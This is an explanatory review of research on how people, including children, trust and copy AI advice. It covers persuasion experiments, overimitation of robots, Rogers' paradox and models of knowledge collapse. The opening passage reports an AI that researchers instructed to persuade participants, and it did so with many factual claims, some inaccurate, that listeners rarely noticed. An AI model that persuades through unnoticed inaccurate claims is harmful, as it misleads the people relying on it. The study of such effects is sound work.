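The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when its length and speed were limited. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had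 lied or made things up.

This fits Maynard's idea, though it doesn't test it. A person who can produce 37 relevant facts in a quarter of an hour has usually studied the subject and may well have a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listeners might use the number of arguments to judge roughly how strong a case is, but their data can't separate this from simpler explanations, such as each extra fact persuading a little more.

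Mercier could also cite some of the results in his favor. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The AI's lead over people was also smaller with participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, which suggests that knowledge gave slight protection.

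Even a brief effect matters when someone acts at once. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by nearly 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. All these participants were paid volunteers, and the AI had instructions to persuade them. The man with the beans only wants a recipe, but he is no better able than they were to notice a false claim among many plausible ones.

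### Labels, hedges and experience

Telling people that a text comes from an AI doesn't seem to make them more wary of it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive, and Cheng and colleagues found the same in experiments on flattering advice.

Hedges might work better, but only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Kubsch summarises earlier studies of AI systems that displayed their confidence or explained their outputs. This sometimes reduced blind reliance, and sometimes made people more willing to accept an output whether or not it was correct. Another approach is to make users think before they see the AI's answer. Colombatto and colleagues' participants gave their own answer first, but still switched more often than not when the advice disagreed.

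Two terms that Kubsch borrows from signal detection, the study of how people tell a signal from noise, help explain why warnings achieve so little. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell correct answers from wrong ones, which depends on what she knows. The criterion is how much suspicion it takes before she checks. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and a relaxed reader looks up 5 of the wrong ones and 9 of the correct ones. A warning might lower her criterion so that she looks up 8 wrong answers, but without more knowledge she might also look up 30 correct ones. A reader who knew the subject better could catch the same 8 while looking up only 9 correct ones.

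Experience with chatbots doesn't automatically bring such knowledge. In Colombatto and colleagues' sample, people who used chatbots often were no more or less likely to take the advice. Users of digital assistants such as Siri took it more often, and users of companion chatbots less often. Kubsch expects that giving every pupil the same AI would widen the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared pupils, because the well-prepared know more to check its answers against. He recommends teaching the habit of checking along with the subject, since a safe classroom tool doesn't protect pupils when they use other tools outside the classroom.

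### Custom passes the same checks

Ordinary vigilance is also weak against custom. Sperber and colleagues think the checks work fairly well on a person speaking face to face, but badly on ideas that have spread through a whole population. If everyone in a village says the same thing, a listener rarely asks whether they all learned it from one source. The idea may also have changed unnoticed as it spread, so even a reliable original source would not guarantee much. Many people go along with accepted views mainly to get on with their neighbours, without ever deciding whether those views are true.

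If the daughters of the Tukanoan cook and of the African cook whose method raises the cyanide content of cassava checked their mothers carefully, each would find an experienced cook who loves her and eats what she cooks. Nothing either mother said about cassava would contradict what her daughter knew. A daughter who asked for reasons would probably get no argument to evaluate.

Sperber and colleagues put more hope in institutions, such as the exams doctors set for other doctors, the questioning of witnesses in court and peer review. These let people rely on strangers they couldn't judge for themselves. Until chemists tested manioc, neither village had an institution that could have found the cyanide. If Henrich is right, the Tukanoan girl is safer because of how her method was filtered over time, which she could not have discovered by judging her mother.

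## Children's trust in and imitation of robots and AI

The Tukanoan girl starts learning to prepare manioc long before she can weigh evidence about it. She relies on two habits that psychologists have studied closely in young children. Selective trust is the tendency to prefer some informants to others, such as those who have been accurate, and it affects whom she learns from. Overimitation, which Levy defends, is copying steps that seem useless, and it helps her learn the whole procedure. Many children now learn from machines too, so these habits may affect what they accept from AI.

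### Choosing whom to believe

*Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) introduced what became the standard test of selective trust. Two people name familiar objects, and one keeps getting the names wrong, for example by calling a cup a ball. They then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the child decides whom to ask and whom to believe. Across three experiments with 119 preschoolers, four-year-olds chose the accurate speaker. Three-year-olds did not, though they preferred a speaker who knew the names to one who didn't.

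Three-year-olds can also keep track of which speaker has been accurate when the task is easier to follow. In a version described in *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), the two speakers kept the same seats, the experimenter repeated what each had said, and the children saw four objects named. Three-year-olds succeeded in this version, so part of their earlier difficulty was probably remembering who had said what.

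Children use other cues besides accuracy. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* reports that by the age of four or five, children prefer to learn from an informative speaker over one who says only things that are true but uninformative, even when they can't know whether the informative speaker is right. Chatbots give informative answers about nearly everything, so this preference would favour them.

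Children can also give too much weight to a good record. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* reports an experiment in which a woman the children didn't know gave them accurate or inaccurate information, then tried to get them to leave the classroom with her. Among three- and four-year-olds, 69 per cent went with her when she had been accurate and 57 per cent when she had not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among 30 children aged five and six, 47 per cent went with the accurate woman and one child went with the inaccurate one. The older children took her record into account, but getting facts right is little evidence that a stranger is safe.

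Ronfard and Lane point out in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants* (2019) that children rarely have to choose between two informants in daily life. The Tukanoan girl learns from her mother, and a child alone with a tablet can ask only the system on it.

### Copying steps that do nothing

Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, compared how the two species learn to get a reward out of a box. A person pushed a rod into a hole in the top, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, which led to the reward. The box was either opaque or clear, and with the clear one, observers could see that the rod did nothing in the top hole.

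Of twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda, those that started with the opaque box made a median of 59 per cent of their insertions into the useless top hole, but only 6 per cent when they moved on to the clear box. Those that started with the clear box mostly ignored the top hole with both boxes. Of sixteen children aged three and four from nurseries in Scotland, those who started with the opaque box used the top hole for 71 per cent of their insertions, and for 80 per cent with the clear box, where they could see that it did nothing.

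The experimenter told the children to do whatever they thought necessary, left the room and filmed them with a hidden camera, so they weren't simply performing for her. Horner and Whiten think children are more likely than chimpanzees to assume that an adult's deliberate actions have a purpose. They cite another experiment in which three-year-olds left out a useless action after the demonstrator had said "Oops".

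Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, gave the name "overimitation" to children's copying of unnecessary actions and tried to stop it. According to Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007), they first taught children that an adult was unreliable and that they should ignore his unnecessary actions. The children then watched an adult take a toy turtle out of a box using some needless steps, and they copied those steps anyway. Time pressure and direct warnings often failed to stop the copying too. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children who watch an adult operate an unfamiliar object come to believe that all his deliberate actions help make it work.

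A rough calculation supports Levy's defence of children's copying. Suppose an unnecessary step takes a learner ten minutes, while leaving out a necessary one is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. She gains by skipping a step only if she is more than 99 per cent sure it does nothing. Copying is therefore a good way to learn manioc processing, where leaving the starch to stand for two days has no visible effect.

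The chimpanzees' method works only if the box is as transparent as it looks. Henrich's imagined mother used much the same method on manioc, whose poison she could not see.

The calculation assumes that each step is either useful or a harmless waste of time. That is a fair assumption about preparing manioc, because people have followed those steps for a long time. But a machine's instructions may include a harmful step, and a child who copies everything will copy that step too.

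### Robots that get things wrong

Most experiments on children's trust in machines have used robots. In *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. Each child watched one informant, either a robot or an adult, name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The informant then named new objects, and the researchers recorded whether the child accepted the names. Hearing one informant is closer to everyday life than choosing between two speakers.

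Children of these ages took past accuracy into account with both people and robots. The younger ones were more willing to believe a person who had been wrong than a robot that had been wrong, but the older ones showed no such difference. If the four groups were equal in size, each had only 30 children, with about 15 in each age group.

Children can also trust an accurate robot over an inaccurate person. The New Daily (2023) describes an experiment in which a woman misnamed familiar objects while Nao, a small humanoid robot, named them correctly. Five-year-olds then tended to accept the robot's names for new objects, and did the same when the researchers replaced Nao with Cozmo, a robot that looks like a toy truck. Three-year-olds trusted the woman and the robot about equally.

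Researchers disagree more about whether children prefer a robot or a person as an informant when neither has made mistakes. According to PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, children who saw a reliable person and a reliable robot chose the robot more often, though older children leaned towards the person. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which young children trusted an accurate robot only if they also believed it could think for itself.

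Children's reactions to errors also change with age. In a word-guessing game, 168 children aged four to seven played with a person or a robot that answered correctly at first and then made mistakes. The older children trusted their partner less than the younger ones did and became even more sceptical after the errors.

*A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 studies of children aged 3 to 17 and separated trust in a robot's competence from social trust, such as willingness to tell it a secret. Children placed slightly more social trust in more human-like robots, by 0.18 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.02 to 0.38, so the true effect could be zero. A typical study had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. To have an 80 per cent chance, researchers comparing two groups would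 need 491 children in each.

Stower and colleagues also found tentative evidence that children trust the competence of more human-like robots less. This finding may partly result from how they sorted the studies. They counted robots that made errors as human-like, because earlier research suggested that people see them that way, and 3 of the 12 relevant competence measures came from comparisons involving errors. If children trusted those robots less, it may simply have been because the robots were wrong.

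### Copying a robot's useless steps

Schleihauf, Hoehl and colleagues (2020), in *Preschoolers' Motivation to Over-Imitate Humans and Robots*, tested 107 German children aged five and six with a clear box full of golden marbles, which they could exchange for stickers. Some children watched a video of either a woman or the robot Nao, who moved a lever and pressed a button before taking out a marble with a magnetic rod. The lever and button weren't connected to anything. Each of these children then had a turn alone in the room. In a second video the same demonstrator took out a marble without the useless steps, and in a third included them again. Another 44 of the children saw no video.

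| Average number of useless steps copied, out of 2 | Woman (29 children) | Robot (34 children) |
|---|---|---|
| After the long method | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| After the short method | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| After the long method again | 1.48 | 1.62 |

In a study by Schleihauf and colleagues, children who had seen no video performed 0.39 useless steps on average. Children who had watched a video copied the robot about as much as they copied the woman, and went back to the long method when the demonstrator did. By then each child had just taken out a marble the short way, so they probably no longer thought the lever mattered. The researchers think the children wanted to get along with the demonstrator or to follow what seemed to be a rule.

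The result doesn't show that robots and people have the same influence. With groups this small, the first-round figures are compatible with children copying about 0.3 fewer steps from the robot than from the woman, or about 0.4 more. The researchers also had the woman imitate the robot's stiff movements to make the videos comparable, which may have made her a less natural person to copy.

Another experiment did find a difference. *Preschool children overimitate robots, but do so less than they overimitate humans* concludes that children start by copying everything and refine their copying later, and that how closely they copy depends on how much they can treat the demonstrator as a social partner. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development*, a review, reports that toddlers imitate robots more as they get older but still imitate people more often.

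Children may also copy a demonstrator who has treated someone badly. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) showed 89 preschoolers someone who had behaved well or badly towards another person. The children copied both equally at first, and preferred the kinder one only once they knew there was more than one way to do the task. A child who gets a single set of instructions from a machine has no other method to compare it with.

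### From robots to assistants and chatbots

In 13 of the 20 studies that Stower and colleagues combined, a person controlled the robot remotely throughout. The researchers usually decided in advance what the robot would say and when it would be wrong. A chatbot, by contrast, produces its own answers, and nobody designs its mistakes to be obvious.

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa were the first talking machines that many children could question freely. Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch found in 2022 that seven- and eight-year-olds tended to prefer a voice assistant for factual questions and a person for personal ones. This preference is more discerning than trusting or distrusting machines in general, but it doesn't protect children from wrong facts, because they take their factual questions to the machine.

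Research on children and chatbots is newer, and much of it consists of small workshops rather than controlled experiments. In 2024 Jaemarie Solyst and colleagues reported on ChatGPT workshops with 26 girls of middle-school age. The girls trusted the chatbot too much at first, and many were disillusioned after the researchers showed them its mistakes. The workshops don't show how many of the girls would have noticed the mistakes on their own.

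The standard test of selective trust uses mistakes that are easy to notice, since even a three-year-old knows that a cup isn't a ball. But children often ask chatbots about things they don't know. Suppose a chatbot is right on 99% of the questions a child can check for herself and 80% of those she can't. If she tries ten questions she can check, she will find no mistakes about nine times in ten. By the standard of these experiments, she then has good reason to trust it, but it will give her a wrong answer to one in five of the questions she needs help with.

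A chatbot usually describes steps instead of demonstrating them, and a child may treat a written instruction differently from an action she has watched. If the chatbot's recipe includes a superfluous step, she also doesn't hear an "Oops" that would tell her the step doesn't belong there.

### What kind of thing children take a machine to be

Research findings are consistent with three accounts of how children see machines. Children may treat a machine as a social model, someone to get along with or learn the rules from. They may treat it as an instrument, like a calculator, and care only whether it works. Or they may put it in a category of its own, between living things and objects, which *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* (van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 2019) discusses as the "new ontological category" hypothesis.

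| If children see an AI as | They should copy its unexplained steps | Evidence in favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social model | Even when they know a shorter way, and more closely if it seems friendly | Children returned to the robot's long method | Five-year-olds preferred an accurate toy truck to an inaccurate woman |
| An instrument | Only when they can't see that a step is useless, and less after errors | Children's trust depends on accuracy | Children copied the robot's lever and button in a clear box |
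| A third kind of thing | In some areas, such as facts, but not in others, such as manners | Older children take different questions to people and machines | Children copied robots less than people whether the steps seemed practical or ritual |

*The Minds That Matter* (2025) gives some support to the idea of a separate category. Its experiments, with 287 children aged six to nine, gave robots different kinds of mind. From about seven and a half, children preferred to get facts from a robot with a thinking mind rather than one with feelings, but they showed no such preference in a social task. A child who thinks this way might follow an AI's recipe but ignore its advice on how to behave at a funeral.

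The interpretations may each be right about different children, or about the same child at different times. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a similar range of explanations for why children copy people, including mistaken beliefs about causes and the belief that everyone ought to do it that way. A child who copied an AI's needless step because she thought everyone ought to do it would also object when her brother left it out. Few of the experiments with robots could have detected such objections, because most tested each child alone.

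All three readings predict much the same thing for advice like the bean recipe. A child who can't tell what the boiling does has no reason to leave it out, whether she sees the chatbot as a friend, a tool or something new. The predictions differ only when she can see that a step is useless, or when the advice is about how to behave. Experiments with clear boxes distinguish the readings well, but they leave out the hidden dangers for which copying matters most.

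The children in these experiments are also an unusual sample. All 20 studies in the meta-analysis took place in Europe or North America, and 18 tested children in a single session. Overimitation has been studied more widely. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copied useless actions more than girls across cultures. But *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation* warns that researchers use such different tasks and scoring methods that their results are hard to combine. A robot is also new to most children in these experiments, and a child who has talked to a chatbot every day since she was four may treat it quite differently.

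Daily use could make a child more careful if she copies everything at first and refines what she copies as she gains experience. But like critical social learning, this corrects only the mistakes she notices, so a girl who learned a manioc shortcut from a chatbot would keep copying it.

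## Why cheap copying need not leave a population better off

A child usually gains by copying a careful adult, as does an adult by copying a well-informed neighbour. Chatbots on phones have made copying easier, but easier copying doesn't necessarily make everyone better off, as the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does biology constrain culture* (1988).

### Rogers' paradox

Suppose the fish in a river gather in one of its many pools. Each morning a villager can search for the right pool herself, which always works but takes time worth 0.3 of a day's catch. Or she can go where a randomly chosen neighbour fished yesterday, which takes no search time. On one night in ten, the fish move to a different pool.

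Suppose a catch is worth *b*, searching reduces the searcher's gain by *c*, and the fish move with probability *u*. A searcher always gains *b* − *c*, which is 0.7 if *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.3. A copier gains *b* if she ends up at the right pool and nothing otherwise.

Let *q* be the chance that a copier is right. The fish must have stayed where they were, which has probability 1 − *u*, and her neighbour must have been right yesterday. If a share *p* of the villagers copy, the neighbour was a searcher with probability 1 − *p*, and so certainly right. With probability *p* he was another copier, who was right with probability *q*. Once the shares have settled,

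*q* = (1 − *u*) × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*]

which rearranges to

*q* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

| Share of villagers who copy | Chance that a copier is right | Average payoff in the village |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 25 per cent | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 47 per cent | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 74 per cent | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90 per cent | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The first copier does very well, because she follows someone who searched yesterday. As copying spreads, more copiers follow other copiers, whose information may be many days old. Copying stops spreading when it does no better than searching, which happens when *bq* = *b* − *c*, or *q* = 1 − *c*/*b*. In this village, it stops when about 74 per cent of people copy. The average payoff is then 0.7, the same as if nobody copied.

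The village would do best if only 47 per cent copied, which would raise the average to 0.76. But copiers would then earn 0.83 and searchers 0.70, so more searchers would start copying. A more settled river would help only temporarily. If the fish moved only one night in 100, about 98 per cent of the villagers would end up copying, and the average would still be 0.7.

Rogers measured payoffs in fitness, so copying spreads in his model because copiers leave more descendants. Copying can invade whenever *u* is smaller than *c*/*b*, even in a very unstable environment. *Does Culture Evolve?* redraws an example of his in which the environment changes four times in five and the cost of learning is nine-tenths of its benefit. By the formula above, 56 per cent of the population would still end up copying. *The evolution of social learning* points out that the result contradicts the common claim that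 culture is adaptive on average for individuals, populations and species.

### Copying that does raise the average

The result is a paradox because people have plainly gained a great deal from culture. But Rogers' copiers are unusually passive. They choose a neighbour at random, go to that neighbour's pool and stay there all day even if they catch nothing.

In 1995 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that the paradox holds as long as copying's only advantage is that it saves the effort of learning. Copying raises the average if it also makes people's own learning easier or more accurate. One way this can happen is for people to learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. Suppose that on any given day searching reduces the payoff by 0.1 for the half of the villagers who happen to be near the river, and by 0.5 for the rest. If the first half search and the others copy,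 searchers earn 0.9, copiers earn 0.82, and nobody gains by switching. The average is 0.86, compared with 0.7 if everyone searched.

Copying can also leave a population better off through cumulative culture, in which each learner starts from a copy and improves it, as the students in Lille did with their wheels.

Chatbot users can work things out themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. A programmer might test her own code but ask a chatbot about tax law. But she has to know which questions she can easily work out herself, and someone has to keep working on tax law.

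In 2007, Magnus Enquist, Kimmo Eriksson and Stefano Ghirlanda proposed critical social learning as another way copying could leave a population better off. A villager first goes to her neighbour's pool. If the fish aren't biting, she searches for the right pool. When everyone does this, everyone ends up at the right pool every day, and each villager searches only on the one day in ten when the fish have moved. Searching reduces that day's payoff by 0.3, so the average payoff is 1 − 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.97. Enquist and colleagues found that this strategy always beats plain copying and usually beats learning alone. It can lose its advantage when people copy very inaccurately, when the environment changes very often, or when copying takes much more effort than learning.

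### Adding an AI that learns from everyone

A language model learns from what people have written, and people then learn from the model. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds a simple version of this loop to Rogers' model. It simulates 1,000 people for 200,000 rounds. In each round, the right behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing, and a person who tries to find it alone succeeds about 63 per cent of the time, after allowing for a penalty for learning alone. People who behave correctly are more likely to survive the round (93 per cent against 85), and newcomers mostly inherit the survivors' way of learning.

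When people could learn only by themselves, the share behaving correctly settled at 0.58. The researchers then added an AI that anyone could copy for free. At the end of each round, the AI took on the population's average behavior, so it was right as often as the average person.

| Change to the simulation | Effect on the share of people behaving correctly |
|---|---|
| Free AI that learns from everyone | None, still 0.58 |
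| Copying other people becomes costlier or less reliable than copying the AI | None |
| AI withheld whenever learning alone would work better | None, though people use the AI much less |
| People learn alone if a copy of the AI's answer fails | Higher |
| AI learns from the world itself, cheaply and well | Higher |
| AI learns from the world itself, cheaply but badly | Lower, unless people check its answers |
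| Each use of the AI weakens people's own learning | Lower than with checking alone |

Withholding the AI when copying it has become less worthwhile than learning alone adds little protection, because people would move away from it then anyway. The riverside villagers gained by choosing when to copy because searching was harder on some days than others, whereas it is equally hard for all of Collins and colleagues' simulated people.

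Checking works because a person ends up wrong only if both the copy and her own attempt fail. If the AI is right 58 per cent of the time and her own attempt fails 37.3 per cent of the time, she ends up right about 84 per cent of the time. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, so the next person's copy is better. The gain was smaller in simulations where the world changed faster.

The researchers also varied how often the AI updated itself. Updating too rarely lowered the share of people behaving correctly, especially in a fast-changing world. More frequent updates added almost nothing beyond a certain point, which depended on how fast the world was changing.

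An AI that learns from the world itself corresponds roughly to one trained on checkable tasks, such as AlphaGo Zero. When this kind of learning took few resources and usually succeeded, the population gained whether or not people checked the AI's answers. When it took few resources but often failed, the AI kept adopting wrong conclusions and passing them on, so checking mattered much more.

To model lost skills, Collins and colleagues reduced a person's chance of learning alone by a tenth each time she used the AI. After ten uses, her success rate would fall from 63 per cent to about 22. The population then did worse than it had with checking and undiminished skills, but not necessarily worse than it would have done without AI. When people could copy either the AI without penalty or other people with some penalty, they shifted to copying people, and the share behaving correctly stayed high.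 Phasing out the AI also let a population recover. But habits in the simulation change because people with bad habits die more often. A real user would have to notice that she was losing a skill, which is difficult if the AI always does the work.

The later journal version, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2026), has the same title and main parts, including the loop in which AI use weakens people's own learning. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises its findings as showing that the paradox still holds once AI is available, and that people resolve it by relearning after a copy fails. It also describes another 2026 model, in which the benefit of a generative AI declines as more people use it and welfare can fall below its level before AI. It objects that such work does not separate the detail lost in copying from the errors that arise because the world has since changed.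 This work has also not tested its numerical predictions on trained language models.

Adding more AI systems does not solve the problem by itself. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) simulated a population with several AI sources, one of which learned only from people who had just learned for themselves. The share behaving correctly settled at 0.578, almost exactly the old figure. It rose well above that when the simulation directed each learner to the source that suited them. To get the same benefit, a real population would need someone who knew which source suited each learner.

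### Mistakes that don't show

Critical social learning and Collins and colleagues' checking both depend on a person being able to tell when a copy has failed, as the villager can when the fish aren't biting.

Suppose instead that the pools differ in how much mercury their fish contain, and that a catch from a contaminated pool is worth nothing. The safe pool changes one night in ten, as before. A villager can find it by testing the water, at a cost of 0.3, but if she copies a neighbour she notices a bad pool only with probability *d*. If everyone copies first and tests only when they notice something wrong, the share who end up at the safe pool is

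*r* = *d* / (1 − (1 − *d*)(1 − *u*)).

If villagers notice one bad pool in ten, only 53 per cent of them end up at the safe one, and the average payoff is 0.51. Testing the water every day would earn 0.7, so some villagers would go back to testing, and the average would return to 0.7, no better than if nobody copied. In this example, critical copying improves on 0.7 only if villagers notice more than about one bad pool in five.

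Critical copying therefore helps with broken code but not with harms that appear slowly. It also doesn't help when an answer is so opaque that its user can't tell what success would look like, such as a recommendation about which of two investments will do better over 30 years.

Rogers assumed that anyone can find the right answer alone with enough effort, but nobody in the Amazon could have found a safe way to prepare manioc like that. For such problems the alternative to copying is guessing, so Rogers' paradox gives no reason to prefer individual learning. Henrich's villagers, unlike Rogers' copiers, can also see which households are healthier. A person who copies a chatbot doesn't see how its other users are faring.

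### Shared knowledge that nobody has a reason to renew

A searcher in Rogers' village gains nothing when her neighbours follow her to the fish. The same gap between who does the work of learning and who benefits from it drives a more pessimistic economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026).

In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the case at hand. A doctor, for example, has to understand both the disease and the patient's symptoms. The same effort produces both kinds of knowledge. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug benefits mainly from fixing her own system, but if she writes up the solution on a public forum, she also adds a little to the knowledge engineers share.

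AI gives people advice about their own case. The more accurate that advice is, the less reason they have to study, and the less they add to the shared stock of general knowledge. This knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes, so the stock shrinks unless people keep renewing it.

People in this model know how accurate the AI is, combine its advice sensibly with what they know, and make better decisions that day than they would have made without it. The harm falls on those who come later and inherit a smaller stock of knowledge. Long-run welfare may therefore rise with the AI's accuracy at first, but beyond some level of accuracy it falls, approaching zero as the advice about individual cases becomes perfect.

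Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can get stuck at zero only if people cut their effort sharply when it brings less reward, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about 34 per cent (1 − 0.9⁴).

When the stock is already small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to the square of the stock, while the effort people choose is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the earlier effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their earlier effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, so the stock keeps shrinking.

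When the elasticity is above 4, a community that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it while the AI is moderately accurate. Once the AI passes a critical accuracy, the community's general knowledge falls to zero, however much it had at the start.

In Rogers' village, a searcher can always get 0.7, however little her neighbours know, so people return to searching when copies get bad enough, and the decline stops. Learners in Acemoglu and colleagues' model have no such guaranteed payoff, because what they find out about their own case is useless without the general knowledge that others have stopped supplying. Their model therefore suits medicine better, since no doctor could rediscover it alone, while Rogers' suits tasks that a person can master from scratch.

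### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption that case-specific advice is worthless without general knowledge is too strong for much everyday advice. A bean recipe works for someone who has never heard of the toxin in the beans. But somebody has to know about the toxin for the recipe to be right, so the assumption is more reasonable for a society as a whole than for each of its members.

Acemoglu and colleagues' basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this is its weakest point. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, whose predictions all biologists can now use. AI's new mathematical proofs are a more recent example. In an extension of the model where AI produces some general knowledge by itself, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, but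 more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another extension, AI also improves the pooling of what people discover, and the stock still dwindles if the pooling doesn't improve too fast.

They also assume that people can't study their own case without adding to general knowledge. If the two are only loosely linked, collapse is less likely. For example, when a 1 per cent cut in effort reduces the contribution to general knowledge by only half a per cent, the trap appears only above an elasticity of 8 instead of 4.

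Nobody has measured how much people cut back their own studying as AI answers improve. Kallel and El Louadi expect this to vary a lot, since licences, reputations and legal liability keep doctors and engineers studying, while other people may stop as soon as a machine answers well enough. They suggest measuring it where firms introduce AI assistants at different times, by tracking how much staff contribute to shared repositories and documentation before and after. They also note that people raised similar alarms about writing, printing and the internet, but accept that AI may differ because it can do the reasoning itself.

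The best evidence of a shrinking stock of knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, compared with similar platforms where people had less access to it or less use for it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline on Wikipedia in subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. But programmers may have moved their reasoning to private chats and company wikis, and people who would have asked routine questions may have been contributing little.

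Evidence that AI use weakens people's own abilities is thinner. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues measured brain activity while people wrote essays. Those using a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, and most couldn't quote from what they had just written. When they later had to write without the model, they did worse than people who had never used it. Kallel and El Louadi call this weak evidence because the study was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute what lower connectivity means. The study doesn't support a figure as precise as the one-tenth loss per use in Collins and colleagues' simulation. Workplace studies have found that customer-support staff solved problems faster with an AI assistant, with the largest gains among the least experienced. They don't show whether those workers were learning or relying on the assistant, or what they did with the time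 they saved.

The proposed remedies require different amounts of government intervention. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that, if knowledge has already run low, the best policy is to suspend personalised AI advice until the stock recovers and then cap its accuracy permanently. Kallel and El Louadi reply that no company would willingly make its product worse, and that regulators would struggle to define accuracy, let alone verify it across borders. Both teams favour better pooling of what people find out. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, but the AI accuracy at which collapse sets in rises slowly. For very large communities, it grows with the logarithm of the community's size, so doubling it requires squaring that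 size.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest a further test that goes beyond the original equations, which hold the AI's accuracy fixed. If a field's shared knowledge is wearing away, AI advice in that field should eventually get worse, because the AI learned from that knowledge. Researchers have not yet observed this in any field.

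## What is lost when many people consult the same few models

Copying can also do harm by making people's practices more alike. If every household in Henrich's account of manioc had taken the same shortcut, the sick would have had nobody healthier to copy.

### A hundred villages

Suppose 100 villages each adopt a new way of preserving food, and each method has a 10 per cent chance of causing an illness that appears 20 years later. If the villages choose independently, about ten will fall ill. The rest will be healthy, and people from a sick village can copy their methods without knowing what was wrong with their own.

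Now suppose all 100 villages ask the same AI model, and it recommends one method. There is a 90 per cent chance that nobody falls ill and a 10 per cent chance that everyone does. The expected number of sick villages is still ten, but if the method is harmful, no healthy village is left for comparison. People could compare their health with their grandparents', but a village may also get new crops, a road and a clinic in 20 years, so they would struggle to tell which change made them ill.

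A mistake can last longer when everyone shares it. Suppose 100 villages each adopt a method that has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If they choose independently, villages with a harmful method see healthier neighbours and drop it after one generation, so the expected harm is ten village-generations of illness. If they all follow the same model, no village has healthier neighbours, and they keep a harmful method for five generations. The expected harm is then 50 village-generations. Even a model that halved the risk to 5 per cent would do worse than independent choice if its mistakes went unnoticed for more than two generations.

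Variety is useless if nobody sees the results, and chatbot users seldom see one another's.

### Two firms and one ranking

A shared tool can make people worse off even when it has no hidden fault. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

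For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each additional pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.5 for a recruiter and by 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate. It puts the best candidate first 59.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.1 per cent for a recruiter. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

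| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both use it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would have had if both had kept their recruiters.

The firm that chooses second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm's ranking and it puts the best candidate last, neither hires her. If the second firm uses its own recruiter instead, the recruiter might still notice her. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has made one hire and might make a better second hire by meeting again the next day to rank the candidates again.

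The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, but in one of the paper's own examples it is about 4 per cent. Sharing a list makes no difference with some kinds of ranking error and can help with others. The paper also points out that such losses are hard to notice, because nothing dramatic happens.

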